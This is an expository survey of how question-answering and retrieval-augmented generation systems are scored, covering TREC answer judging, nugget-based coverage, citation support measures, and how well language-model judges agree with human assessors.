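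A third of the disagreements were between "right" and "not exact". For example, when the question was whom Tom Cruise was married to, some assessors accepted "Kidman" for Nicole Kidman and others did not. At least one assessor chose "not supported" in 606 of the 1,886 disagreements. In 228 of these, the assessors were split only between "right" and "not supported", so they agreed that the answer was correct and exact but disagreed about whether the article supported it. They disagreed even though each answer was only a few words long and had one news article to check, which is close to the easiest case for judging support.

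The assessors' disagreements changed the ranking of systems only slightly, much as with document relevance. Rankings based on different assessors' judgments had an average Kendall's tau of 0.930 for the confidence-weighted score and 0.945 for the number of right answers. Both are a little below the earlier years' figures of 0.956 and 0.967. The confidence-weighted score is less stable because changing one label near the top of a list affects nearly every fraction in the sum.

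Voorhees also estimated how much the choice of questions affected comparisons between runs. She repeatedly drew two separate sets of questions from the 500 and counted how often the sets disagreed about which of two runs was better. Each set could hold at most 250 questions, so she extrapolated the error rates to 500. At that size, a gap of 0.05 between two scores would point to the wrong run about 8% of the time. The gap had to reach 0.07 before the error rate fell below 5%. Changing the assessors had never reversed the order of two runs that far apart. By this standard, the best runs of the groups in third to fifth place were tied, and so were those in sixth to tenth place.

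### Recognising a missing answer

Forty-six of the 500 questions had no known answer in the collection. NIST's assessors had searched and found none, and no system later returned a response that the assessors judged correct. The answer key would be wrong if everyone had overlooked an answer, but it is a reasonable standard for a fixed collection of news articles.

NIST scored NIL responses on precision (how often NIL was correct when a system returned it) and recall (how many of the 46 questions with no answer received a NIL response). Apart from the top-scoring run, the leading systems did poorly on both measures. Many returned NIL when they had failed to find an answer, though a failed search is weak evidence that no answer exists. They put those responses at the bottom of their lists.

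The pattern was similar two years later, when 22 of 230 short-answer questions had no known answer. The counts below follow from the precision and recall figures for some of the most accurate runs, as reported in Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*.

| Group | Share of all questions right | Times it returned NIL | Times NIL was correct (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Computer Corp. | 77% | 14 | 12 |
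| University of Wales, Bangor | 64% | 77 | 19 |
| National University of Singapore | 63% | 18 | 6 |
| Saarland University | 34% | 62 | 11 |
| IBM Research | 31% | 0 | 0 |

Bangor's system returned NIL for 19 of the 22 questions that had no answer, but also for 58 questions that had one. IBM's system never returned NIL. Only the first system in the table was usually correct when it returned NIL and also did so for more than half of the questions that had no answer.

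The scoring did little to discourage guessing, although Voorhees wrote in her 2003 paper that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know". A wrong name and a wrong NIL both scored zero, so a system gained nothing by answering NIL when a guess was more likely to be right. NIL also meant that the collection contained no answer, so a system had no way to report that it had merely failed to find one. Some modern benchmarks fix the scoring problem by penalising errors more than abstentions.

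### Nuggets

Definition questions such as "What is epilepsy?" don't have one exact answer. According to a NIST slide titled *Definition Questions*, they made up about a quarter of an earlier test and were hard for assessors to judge. NIST left them out in 2002 and ran a pilot to find a better way of scoring them. The pilot had 25 questions and eight runs from six research groups.

Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes the resulting method. An assessor reads all the systems' answers, does some searching, and then writes a list of nuggets. A nugget is a fact specific enough that the assessor can decide, yes or no, whether an answer contains it. The assessor labels some nuggets "vital", meaning that a good answer must include them. Later papers call the others "okay". The assessor then records which nuggets each system's answer contains, whatever their wording.

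Recall is the share of vital nuggets that the answer contains. Precision was harder because assessors could not count all the facts in an answer. One answer about the actor Christopher Reeve included the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", and it is anyone's guess how many facts that is. NIST used length instead. An answer gets an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contains, whether vital or okay. Precision is 1 if the answer fits within the allowance. Otherwise

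precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

which is the same as allowance divided by length. A single score, F, then combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F = (β² + 1) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The number β sets how much more recall counts than precision. It was 5 in the pilot and in TREC 2003.

For the Reeve question, the assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: that he was an actor, that he had an accident, and his treatment. One answer contained the first two and also mentioned his work as an activist, an okay nugget. Recall was 2/3 and the allowance was 300 characters. The answer had only about 170, so precision was 1 and

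F = 26 × 1 × (2/3) / (25 × 1 + 2/3) ≈ 0.68

If the system had padded the same answer to 600 characters, precision would have halved, but F would have fallen only to 0.66.

Systems could exploit this emphasis on recall. In the 2003 track, which had 50 definition questions, the technology company BBN tried returning up to 1,000 sentences that mentioned the subject of the question, after using a simple method to remove repeats. Hildebrandt and colleagues report that this scored 0.493, higher than every run except BBN's more sophisticated ones. The median was 0.192. NIST lowered β from 5 to 3 the following year because the higher value had favoured recall too much.

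Another weakness of the formula matters more for today's systems. It penalizes a false sentence only for its length, just as it penalizes a true but unimportant sentence. Systems still had to attach a document to each piece of a definition, but the score didn't depend on whether the document supported that piece. The track had checked support for every short answer, but it dropped the check from the score once answers became longer.

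### How reliable nugget scores are

In the pilot, two assessors each made their own nugget lists and judged all eight runs. Their rankings differed only in the order of two runs with nearly equal scores. Larger tests exposed more problems.

Assessors often missed nuggets. Hildebrandt and colleagues submitted identical definition answers three times in 2003 and got scores of 0.309, 0.282 and 0.282. They counted 48 nuggets, across 13 of the 50 questions, that assessors had not recognised consistently. The answer to "Who is Alger Hiss?" scored 0.671 once and zero twice. Other decisions were close, such as the ruling that "New York civil rights activist" did not match the nugget "Harlem civil rights leader". Some nugget lists also contained the same fact several times in different words, and a list could easily omit a fact that no system had returned.

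Azzopardi, Baillie and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-assessor consistency in question answering*, also had the same assessors judge identical answers twice, this time by accident. They had submitted 137 answers to 30 questions as two separate runs in 2006. The totals were close, at 86 and 89 nuggets, but the assessors had judged about 13% of the nuggets differently. Overlap between an assessor's two sets of judgments averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. It was 0.97 for questions about whether goods had moved between two places but only 0.54 for questions about someone's position on an issue, where the nuggets were more abstract. With only six questions of each type, this is weak evidence that one judgment may not be enough for answers about opinions. Lin and Zhang (2007), in *Deconstructing nuggets*, used double judgments from the same year's test to simulate how much such inconsistency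 changes the scores.

The choice between vital and okay caused the most trouble. In one 2005 question, about the F16 fighter aircraft, the only vital nugget was that the first F16s were built in 1974, so an answer that covered everything else scored zero. Questions on which many runs score zero do little to distinguish a mediocre answer from a useless one. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that at least half the runs scored zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005.

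The same researchers asked nine more people to label the existing nuggets as vital or okay. Rankings under the new labels had an average tau of 0.90 with the official 2003 ranking and 0.92 with the 2004 one. *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Lin and Demner-Fushman, 2005) had earlier assigned the labels at random and still found an average tau of 0.82 for 2003 and 0.84 for 2004, using the same β of 3. Most of the agreement therefore came from which nuggets the answers contained and how long the answers were, and the assessors' opinions about importance added only a little. In the random trials for 2004, two runs came first almost equally often, one 511 times out of 1,000 and the other 463.

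As a remedy, Lin and Demner-Fushman proposed in 2006 to weight each nugget according to how many assessors call it vital, a method they called a nugget pyramid. Combining ten people's labels raised the average tau with individual assessors to between 0.93 and 0.94, and cut the number of questions with a median of zero to 17, 23 and 27 in the three years. Adding a second assessor produced most of the gain in tau, and about five assessors produced most of the reduction in zero medians.

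*Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) compared the pyramid scores that TREC tried in 2006 with the ordinary scores. With pyramid scores, 617 of the 1,711 pairs of runs differed significantly, up from 557, and the method took each assessor a couple of extra hours. One person's labels could also change over time. The assessor for a question about Prince Edward's wedding first marked the couple's long courtship as vital and later marked it as okay. The two scoring methods agreed almost perfectly on a run's average over 75 questions (a correlation of 0.987), but less well on single answers (0.870). Nugget scores are therefore much safer for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular answer is good.

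Even average scores are reliable only over many questions. Voorhees's analysis of the 2003 results found that, with 50 definition questions, two runs' scores had to differ by at least 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few runs differed by that much.

### What the tests left out

The 2002 test came closest to checking a cited answer properly, but only for answers of a few words. It could not score a paragraph that mixed correct, unsupported and false sentences. The definition questions allowed longer answers, but these were unordered sets of fragments, mostly copied from articles. Copying gives a system fewer chances to distort a source than rewriting and combining several sources.

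Each answer also came with a single document, so assessors never had to decide whether two articles together supported a claim that neither supported alone, or what to do when a second citation contradicted the first. The news articles came from three established organisations, and the collection had no advertising pages, forum posts or pages written to mislead. The track therefore did not test whether systems could choose trustworthy sources.

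Systems expressed confidence only through an answer's position in a list. No system wrote "probably" or "one source claims", and the exactness rule would have discouraged such wording. The 2002 results show that some systems could sort their good answers from their bad ones, but they can't show whether a system can express doubt in words that readers will understand correctly.

Even with answers this short, the judgments were hard to reuse. Voorhees concluded that they could not be used to accurately score a run that the assessors had not judged. Nugget lists were easier to reuse because they stay the same when an answer's wording changes, but someone still has to match them to each new answer. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) automated the matching by counting how many of a nugget's words appeared in an answer. The rankings from their best version correlated with the official results at a tau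 of 0.83 to 0.89 for the 2003 and 2004 runs. But counting words misses paraphrases and cannot distinguish "was convicted" from "was never convicted". TREC returned to the problem in its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models both wrote the nuggets and matched them to answers.

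## Human judgments of cited answers: support and coverage

Assessors judging a paragraph with citations need a test of support that works for any statement. Rashkin and colleagues proposed one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2022). A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would accept it with "according to this source" in front. The test doesn't check whether the source is correct, so the false statement that the Fenwell footbridge opened in 1913 passes when it cites the Gazette's article.

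The reader also has to know what the statement means. If an answer about a town with two bridges contains the sentence "It opened in 1931", the reader can't check it against a page without knowing which bridge "it" is. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, adopted the definition and trained their annotators on such cases. When someone asked whether it is wrong to exaggerate in a letter of recommendation and the system answered "Yes, it is wrong", annotators had to read this as a claim about exaggerating in such letters. They worked out the meaning from the query and the rest of the answer, ignoring the cited pages, because they might otherwise have given a vague sentence whatever meaning the page supported.

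### Four search systems in early 2023

Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They sent each system 1,450 queries from 12 sets. The queries included real Google searches, how-to queries, debate topics, questions posted minutes earlier on a Reddit forum, and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

Thirty-four people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the answers. They first saw each answer without its citations and rated how fluent and how helpful it was. They then removed sentences that needed no citation and compared the rest with the cited pages.

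The guidelines required a citation for nearly every sentence about the outside world, even "The sky is blue," but not for questions, commands or statements about the speaker. "The moon landing was staged" therefore needed a source, while "I believe that the moon landing was staged" did not. A system that put "I believe" before its weakest claims would have removed them from the count of sentences needing citations.

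The study defined two scores:

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / statements that need a citation

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statements. P is the number that support only part of a statement, counted only when the statement's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. For example, a sentence claiming that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol might cite one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both count as good citations.

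The paper's opening example is a three-sentence answer about discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope. The first sentence has no citation. The second says the telescope took the first direct image of an exoplanet and captured the Pillars of Creation, and it cites two pages. NASA's page says only that researchers used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet, so it doesn't support the sentence. CNN's page supports only the part about the Pillars. The third sentence has one citation, which fully supports it. Recall and precision are both 1/3.

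| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, only about half the statements were fully supported. YouChat lowers that average considerably because it seldom cited anything, and the average for the other three systems is 65%. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, so its scores cover a different set of questions from the other systems' scores.

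Average recall also depends on the mix of queries. It was 65.9% for Google searches with a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph, but 44.3% for the All Souls questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that systems write unsupported sentences when the search finds no page that answers the question directly. They also checked whether old Reddit questions were unfairly easy, since a system could find the original thread. Answers cited the forum for 17.6% of the old questions and less than 1% of the new ones, but recall was only slightly higher for the old questions (48.5% against 46.0%).

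Systems with better citations tended to give answers that seemed less useful. Perceived usefulness had a correlation of −0.96 with citation precision and −0.53 with citation recall, but each correlation is based on only four points, one per system. Without YouChat, the correlation for recall changes to +0.96, so there is no real evidence that citing more of an answer makes it seem less useful. The correlation for precision stays negative (−0.92), though with only three points. The later version of *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* reports only the result for precision.

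Liu and colleagues attribute that result to copying. Bing Chat's sentences were closest to the wording of the cited pages, which made it easy for the citations to support them. When asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from two pages. Both citations were accurate, but the answer was about the wrong subject. YouChat discussed society but cited nothing. The annotators rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so YouChat's high rating shows only how useful its answers seemed to someone who had not checked them. The researchers did not think the trade-off between support and perceived usefulness was unavoidable.

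To check the labels, three people judged each of 250 answers. Pairs of annotators agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement, including agreement by chance. If the label were a simple yes or no and three quarters of citations were good, people labelling at random in that proportion would agree about 62% of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be roughly 0.5. All four systems have since changed or been replaced, and later audits cover newer ones.

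### Longer questions at TREC

The questions in TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation are much longer than most searches. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the track's second edition, which had 105 topics of two or three sentences each. An automatic process generated them from clusters of related search queries. One topic covers how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports.

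Systems had to answer in at most 400 words and cite passages from a large web collection for individual sentences. Some groups ran their own searches, while others took a ranked list of passages from the organisers and only wrote the answer.

Language models split each topic into sub-topics, and people corrected the lists. The sport topic has nine sub-topics, such as "Athlete compensation issues" and "Inclusion in sports". Models then extracted nuggets from the relevant passages, and NIST's assessors edited the nuggets, marked their importance and matched each one to a sub-topic. For the fully manual scores, assessors judged whether each nugget was fully present, partly present or absent in each answer.

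The track's main coverage score is the share of vital nuggets that are fully present. A second score counts a sub-topic as covered if at least one of its nuggets is fully present. The overview illustrates the scoring with five nuggets from the sport topic:

| Nugget (shortened) | Sub-topic | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay is unequal and controversial (vital) | Athletes' pay | Fully |
| International events foster national pride (vital) | Culture | Partly |
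| Business interests shape pay and media rights (vital) | Business | Partly |
| Leagues profit most from broadcasting, sponsors and merchandise | Business | No |
| Sport builds community identity | Society | Fully |

On these five alone, the vital score is 1/3 and sub-topic coverage is 2/4. Partly present nuggets earn nothing on either score.

### Weighted precision and recall

For support, assessors compared each sentence with the first passage it cited. Full support earned 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A sentence without a citation automatically counted as unsupported. The two scores divide the same total by different numbers:

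weighted precision = total points / sentences with a citation

weighted recall = total points / all sentences

In the track's example, an answer has three sentences. One passage partly supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third sentence has no citation.

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Under the rules of the 2023 study, the same answer would get a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.33, because a partly supporting citation gets no credit unless other citations supply the rest of the support. Scores from the track and the study therefore can't be compared directly.

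### The manual results

The assessors manually scored coverage for only 22 of the topics, which they chose by preference, and support for only 17. The table shows eight of the 20 runs that have both manual scores.

| Run | Vital nuggets fully present | Sub-topics covered | Weighted recall (support) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
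| combined | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| wingii-v3-gpt | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The run with the best coverage fully included fewer than two in five vital nuggets, and its support score was below the track median. The run with the best support came last on coverage. In the abstracts NIST published for the track, its developers describe it as a simple baseline that joined text together, followed by a step that refined the result.

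Across all 20 runs, the ranking by vital nuggets and the ranking by support are almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of about −0.05, so neither score can substitute for the other. This doesn't mean that a system has to sacrifice one for the other. KG-AG-1 had much weaker support than runs with similar coverage, and its support score of 0.16 is so low that it may reflect a fault in how the system attached its citations.

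The team that built no-llm-refined also applied a refining step to its main system. The system's support score rose from 0.58 to 0.69, and the team reports that coverage stayed the same, as the automatic nugget scores show. But when assessors matched the nuggets by hand, the share of vital nuggets covered fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and sub-topic coverage fell from 0.40 to 0.36. With 22 topics, drops of that size could easily be due to chance.

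### Only the first citation

Checking only one citation per sentence saves a great deal of labour, but it puts answers that combine sources at a disadvantage. For the sentence about the two benefits of cycling, an assessor who reads only the first page will find partial support and award half a point, although the two pages together support the whole sentence. This disadvantage matters because combining sources is much of the reason for having a system write an answer.

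The rule can also make a score too high. If a sentence cites one good passage and then four irrelevant ones, the track gives it a weighted precision of 1, even though a reader who opened the second link would find nothing useful. Under the 2023 definition, its precision would be 1/5.

With one judgment per sentence, precision and recall can differ only when some sentences have no citation. More than 20 runs have identical scores because every sentence in them has a citation. For the others, dividing recall by precision gives roughly the share of sentences with a citation. The run grilllab-gpt45-gen had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, so about 40% of its sentences cited nothing. Weighted precision is therefore closer to a measure of how well the first citation supports a cited sentence than to the share of all citations that are accurate.

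### Sentences without citations

Counting uncited sentences as unsupported prevents a system from scoring well by citing a source for one safe sentence and leaving all the doubtful ones uncited.

The rule penalizes ordinary prose. The track's sample answer on sport has 13 sentences, four of them without citations. One is a general opening. Two others, about inequality in leadership and Black women's representation in certain sports, come just before a cited sentence on the cost of equipment. A reader might assume that this citation covers all three sentences, but the scoring counts it only for the sentence it is attached to. Even if all nine cited sentences had full support, the answer's weighted recall would be 9/13, or 0.69.

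A more serious problem for honesty is that a system has no passage to cite for a statement like "I found nothing on how coaches are paid." The statement may be true and useful, but under the track's rule a system would score higher by leaving it out. Liu and colleagues' annotators would have removed it before scoring because it is about the system itself.

### Sentences, claims and whole answers

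A long sentence often contains several claims, and full support requires the passage to back all of them. One answer in the track's examples claims that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates and that racial inequality remains a critical concern. The cited passage mentions Robinson and integration, and the label is partial support. The same label applies whether a passage backs nine details out of ten or only one.

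This makes scores depend on punctuation. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, and its citations back eight of them.

| How the ten claims are written | Weighted recall (TREC 2025) | Citation recall (2023 study) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten sentences, one claim each | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two sentences of five, both unsupported claims in one | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Two sentences of five, one unsupported claim in each | 0.50 | 0 |

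The facts and sources are the same in every row. Half points reduce the effect but don't remove it, so a system that writes short sentences can outscore one that writes long ones without being more faithful to its sources.

Judging claims separately would fix this if assessors could agree on what a claim is. "Cats and dogs are common pets" might be one claim or two. Liu and colleagues used sentences because they found no clear linguistic definition of a claim. Splitting a sentence also brings back the problem of context. In the sport answer, assessors have to rewrite "They also foster unity" as "Sports also foster unity" before they can check it, and a careless rewrite could change its meaning.

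A person who intends to rely on a whole answer needs to know how often every statement in an answer is supported, which is a stricter measure than the average over sentences. If each of four statements independently has a 70% chance of being supported, all four will be supported only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). In practice, unsupported statements may cluster in a few bad answers, which would make the figure higher, but an average over sentences can't show whether they do. The average also gives every sentence equal weight, so an unsupported claim about a medicine's dose counts the same as an unsupported remark about its history.

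### Copying a poor source, or saying little

Anyone who optimises only for support can score well with little effort. One of the track's examples of full support is a sentence describing the societal impact of sports as "multi-faceted, encompassing athlete compensation, inclusion, cultural influence, and the business side". The sentence mostly repeats the question, but an answer containing only that sentence and its citation would get a perfect 1 for both weighted precision and weighted recall.

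Such an answer gets a low coverage score because it includes few or no vital facts. Such answers probably explain much of the difference between no-llm-refined's scores on the two measures. Another run, bm25-rz7b-2025a, used a method that put a reference before every statement. It had a weighted precision of 0.78, but its automatic nugget scores were near the bottom of the track.

The correction is only partial because nobody checked the two properties together. Pradeep and colleagues noted that the 2024 track's nugget scores ignored support, and the 2025 track also scores the two separately. A system can get credit for a vital fact it wrote from memory without a citation, and get its support points from trivial sentences. In Kun-Third, 39% of vital nuggets were present and weighted recall was 0.36, but these averages don't show whether the vital facts were in supported sentences. Testers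 could find out by counting a nugget only when the sentence containing it is also fully supported.

Nugget scores also do not penalize false statements. The 2003 definition questions had a length penalty, whereas the 2025 coverage scores rely on the 400-word limit. Within that limit, an extra wrong sentence does not lower a system's coverage score. It usually lowers the support score, unless the system copied the error from the page it cites.

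Coverage scores don't penalize copying a poor source, because the nuggets come from the same collection as the citations. If the Gazette's article were the only relevant passage, "opened in 1913" could become a vital nugget, and an answer that repeated the misprint would get full marks for support and coverage. The track's own examples include a weak source, a passage labelled relevant to the sport topic that contains an advertisement for UKEssays.com, which sells help with student essays. The relevance and support grades gave assessors no reason to mark the passage down for the advertisement.

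### Support labels and relevance labels

An assessor judging support decides whether a passage backs a sentence that a system has written, and uses the topic only to work out what the sentence means. This differs from judging relevance, where the assessor decides whether the passage helps with the topic itself.

A passage can fully support a sentence even if it is irrelevant to the topic. For example, the pages Bing Chat cited fully supported its sentences about biological evolution but did not help answer the question about society.

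Relevance and coverage also differ. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) points out that assessors normally judge relevance one document at a time, so ten documents can all get high grades while covering the same aspect of a topic. The 2025 track addressed this by grading passages from 0 to 4 by how many sub-topics they covered, but two passages that each cover three sub-topics may cover the same three.

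If a sentence is labeled as covering a nugget and a passage is labeled as fully supporting the sentence, the passage should contain the nugget too. Samuel and colleagues used this reasoning to check a language model's labels in their work on RAGTIME, another 2025 TREC track in which systems wrote cited reports. The model had labeled which documents contained which nuggets. The researchers inferred links between documents and nuggets from the assessors' support and coverage labels, and found that the model had identified 72% of those links. They then read 60 of the pairs the model had missed, and the document supported the nugget in only 17. If that sample is typical, about a fifth of all the inferred links (0.28 × 43/60) were wrong, even though they came from assessors' labels. An assessor may have been too generous in matching the sentence to the nugget or in judging its support. Such small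 errors may not matter much when testers average each type of label separately, but they add up when testers combine the two types.

None of these labels establishes that a statement is true. Liu and colleagues deliberately measured whether readers could check a statement, and left readers to decide whether it was true. To judge truth, assessors need evidence from outside the answer and its citations, as the organisers of TREC's health track had when they determined the answer to each medical question in advance.

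## Language models as judges of relevance and support

For TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, NIST's assessors made 10,907 judgments to check only the first citation in each sentence, for 45 runs on 36 topics. The track had 301 topics, so most never got a human check of support. An automatic judge, a model that assigns labels in place of a person, can cover every topic for the cost of running the model.

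### How automatic judges work

An entailment model takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second. Given "The footbridge opened in May 1931", it should accept "The footbridge opened in the 1930s" and reject "The footbridge opened in 1913". ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, joins all the passages that a statement cites and uses an entailment model to check whether together they imply the statement. Two passages that each support half of a statement can therefore earn full credit. A citation counts as useless if it doesn't support the statement alone and the other citations together do. The verdict is yes or no, so a statement with nine supported details and one unsupported detail should fail.

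Most newer judges are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. *UMBRELA* (2024) describes an open-source tool of the same name that reproduces a relevance judge from Microsoft's Bing search engine. The tool prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade a passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query and 1 if it is related but answers no part of it. A passage with at least part of an answer gets 2 if the answer is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if the whole passage is about the query. The prompt tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wanted and how trustworthy the passage is, then to output only the grade.

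*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoNuggetizer, a tool that automates both steps of nugget scoring, which are listing facts, called nuggets, and checking answers for them. GPT-4o reads the relevant passages and repeatedly updates a list of up to 30 facts, each at most 12 words long. It then labels each fact as vital or okay, and the tool keeps the top 20. For a question about African rulers' part in the triangular trade, one nugget was that they exchanged slaves for firearms. To score an answer, the model checks it against up to ten nuggets at a time and marks each as fully present, partly present or absent.

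A support judge receives a sentence and a passage that the sentence cites. In its 2024 prompt, TREC suggested that GPT-4o put "according to the citation" before the sentence, much as human annotators do, and asked it to choose full, partial or no support without explaining why.

### Relevance and nuggets at TREC 2024

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, scored 77 retrieval runs from 19 teams with UMBRELA's grades and then with those of NIST's assessors, who judged 27 topics without seeing the model's output. Pradeep and colleagues made a similar comparison of nugget scores for 45 runs, using 36 topics for which assessors had edited the model's draft nuggets and matched them to the answers by hand. The table shows the agreement between the automatic and human rankings, measured by Kendall's tau.

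| Automatic scores | Human scores | Tau over all topics | Average tau for one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMBRELA, top 20 results | Manual grades | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| UMBRELA, top 100 results | Manual grades | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| AutoNuggetizer | Edited nuggets, manual matching | 0.89 | 0.49 |

Across all topics, the rankings of systems agree about as closely as rankings from two human assessors do. They agree less on a single topic because errors do not cancel out, and a tau of 0.49 means that about a quarter of the pairs of systems are in a different order. Pradeep and colleagues therefore consider their method unsuitable for finding faults in individual answers.

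UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. Of an average of 332 passages per topic, it graded 108 as unrelated to the query, while the assessors gave that grade to 172. Some of the extra leniency came from inferring what a passage left unstated. For a query about what Marius changed in Rome, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a list of clues that described him without naming him, and the assessor rejected it. The assessors made odd decisions too. One gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage for a query about cancer rates on "the east coast". UMBRELA rejected the passage, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with that grade. They had no second set of human grades for the same topics, so they could not tell whether UMBRELA differed from an assessor more than another assessor would have.

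GPT-4o judged nuggets more strictly than the assessors did, marking 27.2% of the same edited nuggets as fully present, compared with the assessors' 35.6%. It often chose "partly present" instead, which receives no credit in the track's main coverage score.

Automating only the matching gave better results than automating everything. When people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o matched them to the answers, the average per-topic tau rose from 0.49 to 0.66. Editing took assessors about an hour per topic, while writing nuggets without a draft took two and a half. But a draft may influence the person who edits it. On 20 other topics, where assessors wrote the nuggets themselves, tau between the fully automatic and human rankings was only 0.73. Some of this drop comes from using fewer topics, since tau was 0.83 on 20 of the topics with edited nuggets. The drafts' influence may explain the rest.

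### The 2024 support study

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with NIST's assessors on 45 runs and 36 topics. For 22 topics, assessors labelled each sentence and its first cited passage from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

| Condition | Pairs judged | "No support", assessors | "No support", GPT-4o | Exact agreement |
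|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 6,742 | 2,338 (35%) | 1,211 (18%) | 56% |
| Model's label shown | 4,165 | 1,277 (31%) | 790 (19%) | 72% |

Two judges who assigned the three labels at random, at these same rates, would agree on 34% of the pairs in the first row. Kappa is therefore about 0.33 when assessors labeled from scratch and about 0.57 when they saw the model's label. The model's labels may have helped assessors notice evidence, or assessors may have deferred to them. The topics also differed between the two conditions, so the study can't separate these explanations.

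On the same sentences, the assessors chose "no support" 35% of the time and GPT-4o chose it 18% of the time, so estimates of how often citations fail depend heavily on the judge. In 15% of all the pairs judged from scratch, GPT-4o chose partial support where the assessor chose no support, which adds half a point to the score each time.

Most systems gained from this leniency, so their ranking changed less than their scores. Tau between the human and automatic rankings was above 0.79 for both weighted precision and weighted recall, in both conditions. A tau of 0.79 means that the two rankings order about one pair of systems in ten differently.

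Thakur and colleagues also checked who was right when GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed. They sampled 537 disagreements and had another person and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B label them afresh. For the topics judged from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs and the original assessor on 31%, with kappas of 0.29 and −0.03. The results for the other topics were similar, at 52% and 37%, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.07.

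These kappas cover only pairs on which GPT-4o and the first assessor had disagreed, so they do not measure general agreement. If the new person had accepted every label those two shared, which nobody tested, overall agreement on the topics judged from scratch would be roughly 78% with GPT-4o (0.56 + 0.44 × 0.51) and 70% with the first assessor. This gap is much smaller than the kappas suggest, and it depends on one person's opinion.

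Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o even more often. On the topics judged from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Both models labeled about half of the disputed pairs "partial support", while the new person labeled half of them "full support".

Some of the assessors' errors were careless. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Assessors occasionally accepted a sentence that the passage did not support at all, perhaps because they already believed it. GPT-4o's errors included overlooking claims at the ends of sentences, treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same thing, and rating passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with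 the sentence.

### Runs, topics and scores in 2025

The organisers of the 2025 track used newer models as judges. GPT-4.1 matched nuggets, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, judged support. In their overview, Upadhyay and colleagues again found that automatic and human scores ranked runs similarly over all topics and less similarly on single topics. The scores themselves, however, were far apart, as six of the runs show.

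| Run | Vital nuggets, assessors | Vital nuggets, GPT-4.1 | Support, assessors | Support, GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| combined | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| wingii-v3-gpt | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

(Support here is weighted recall. Both sets of nugget scores use the same human-edited nuggets.)

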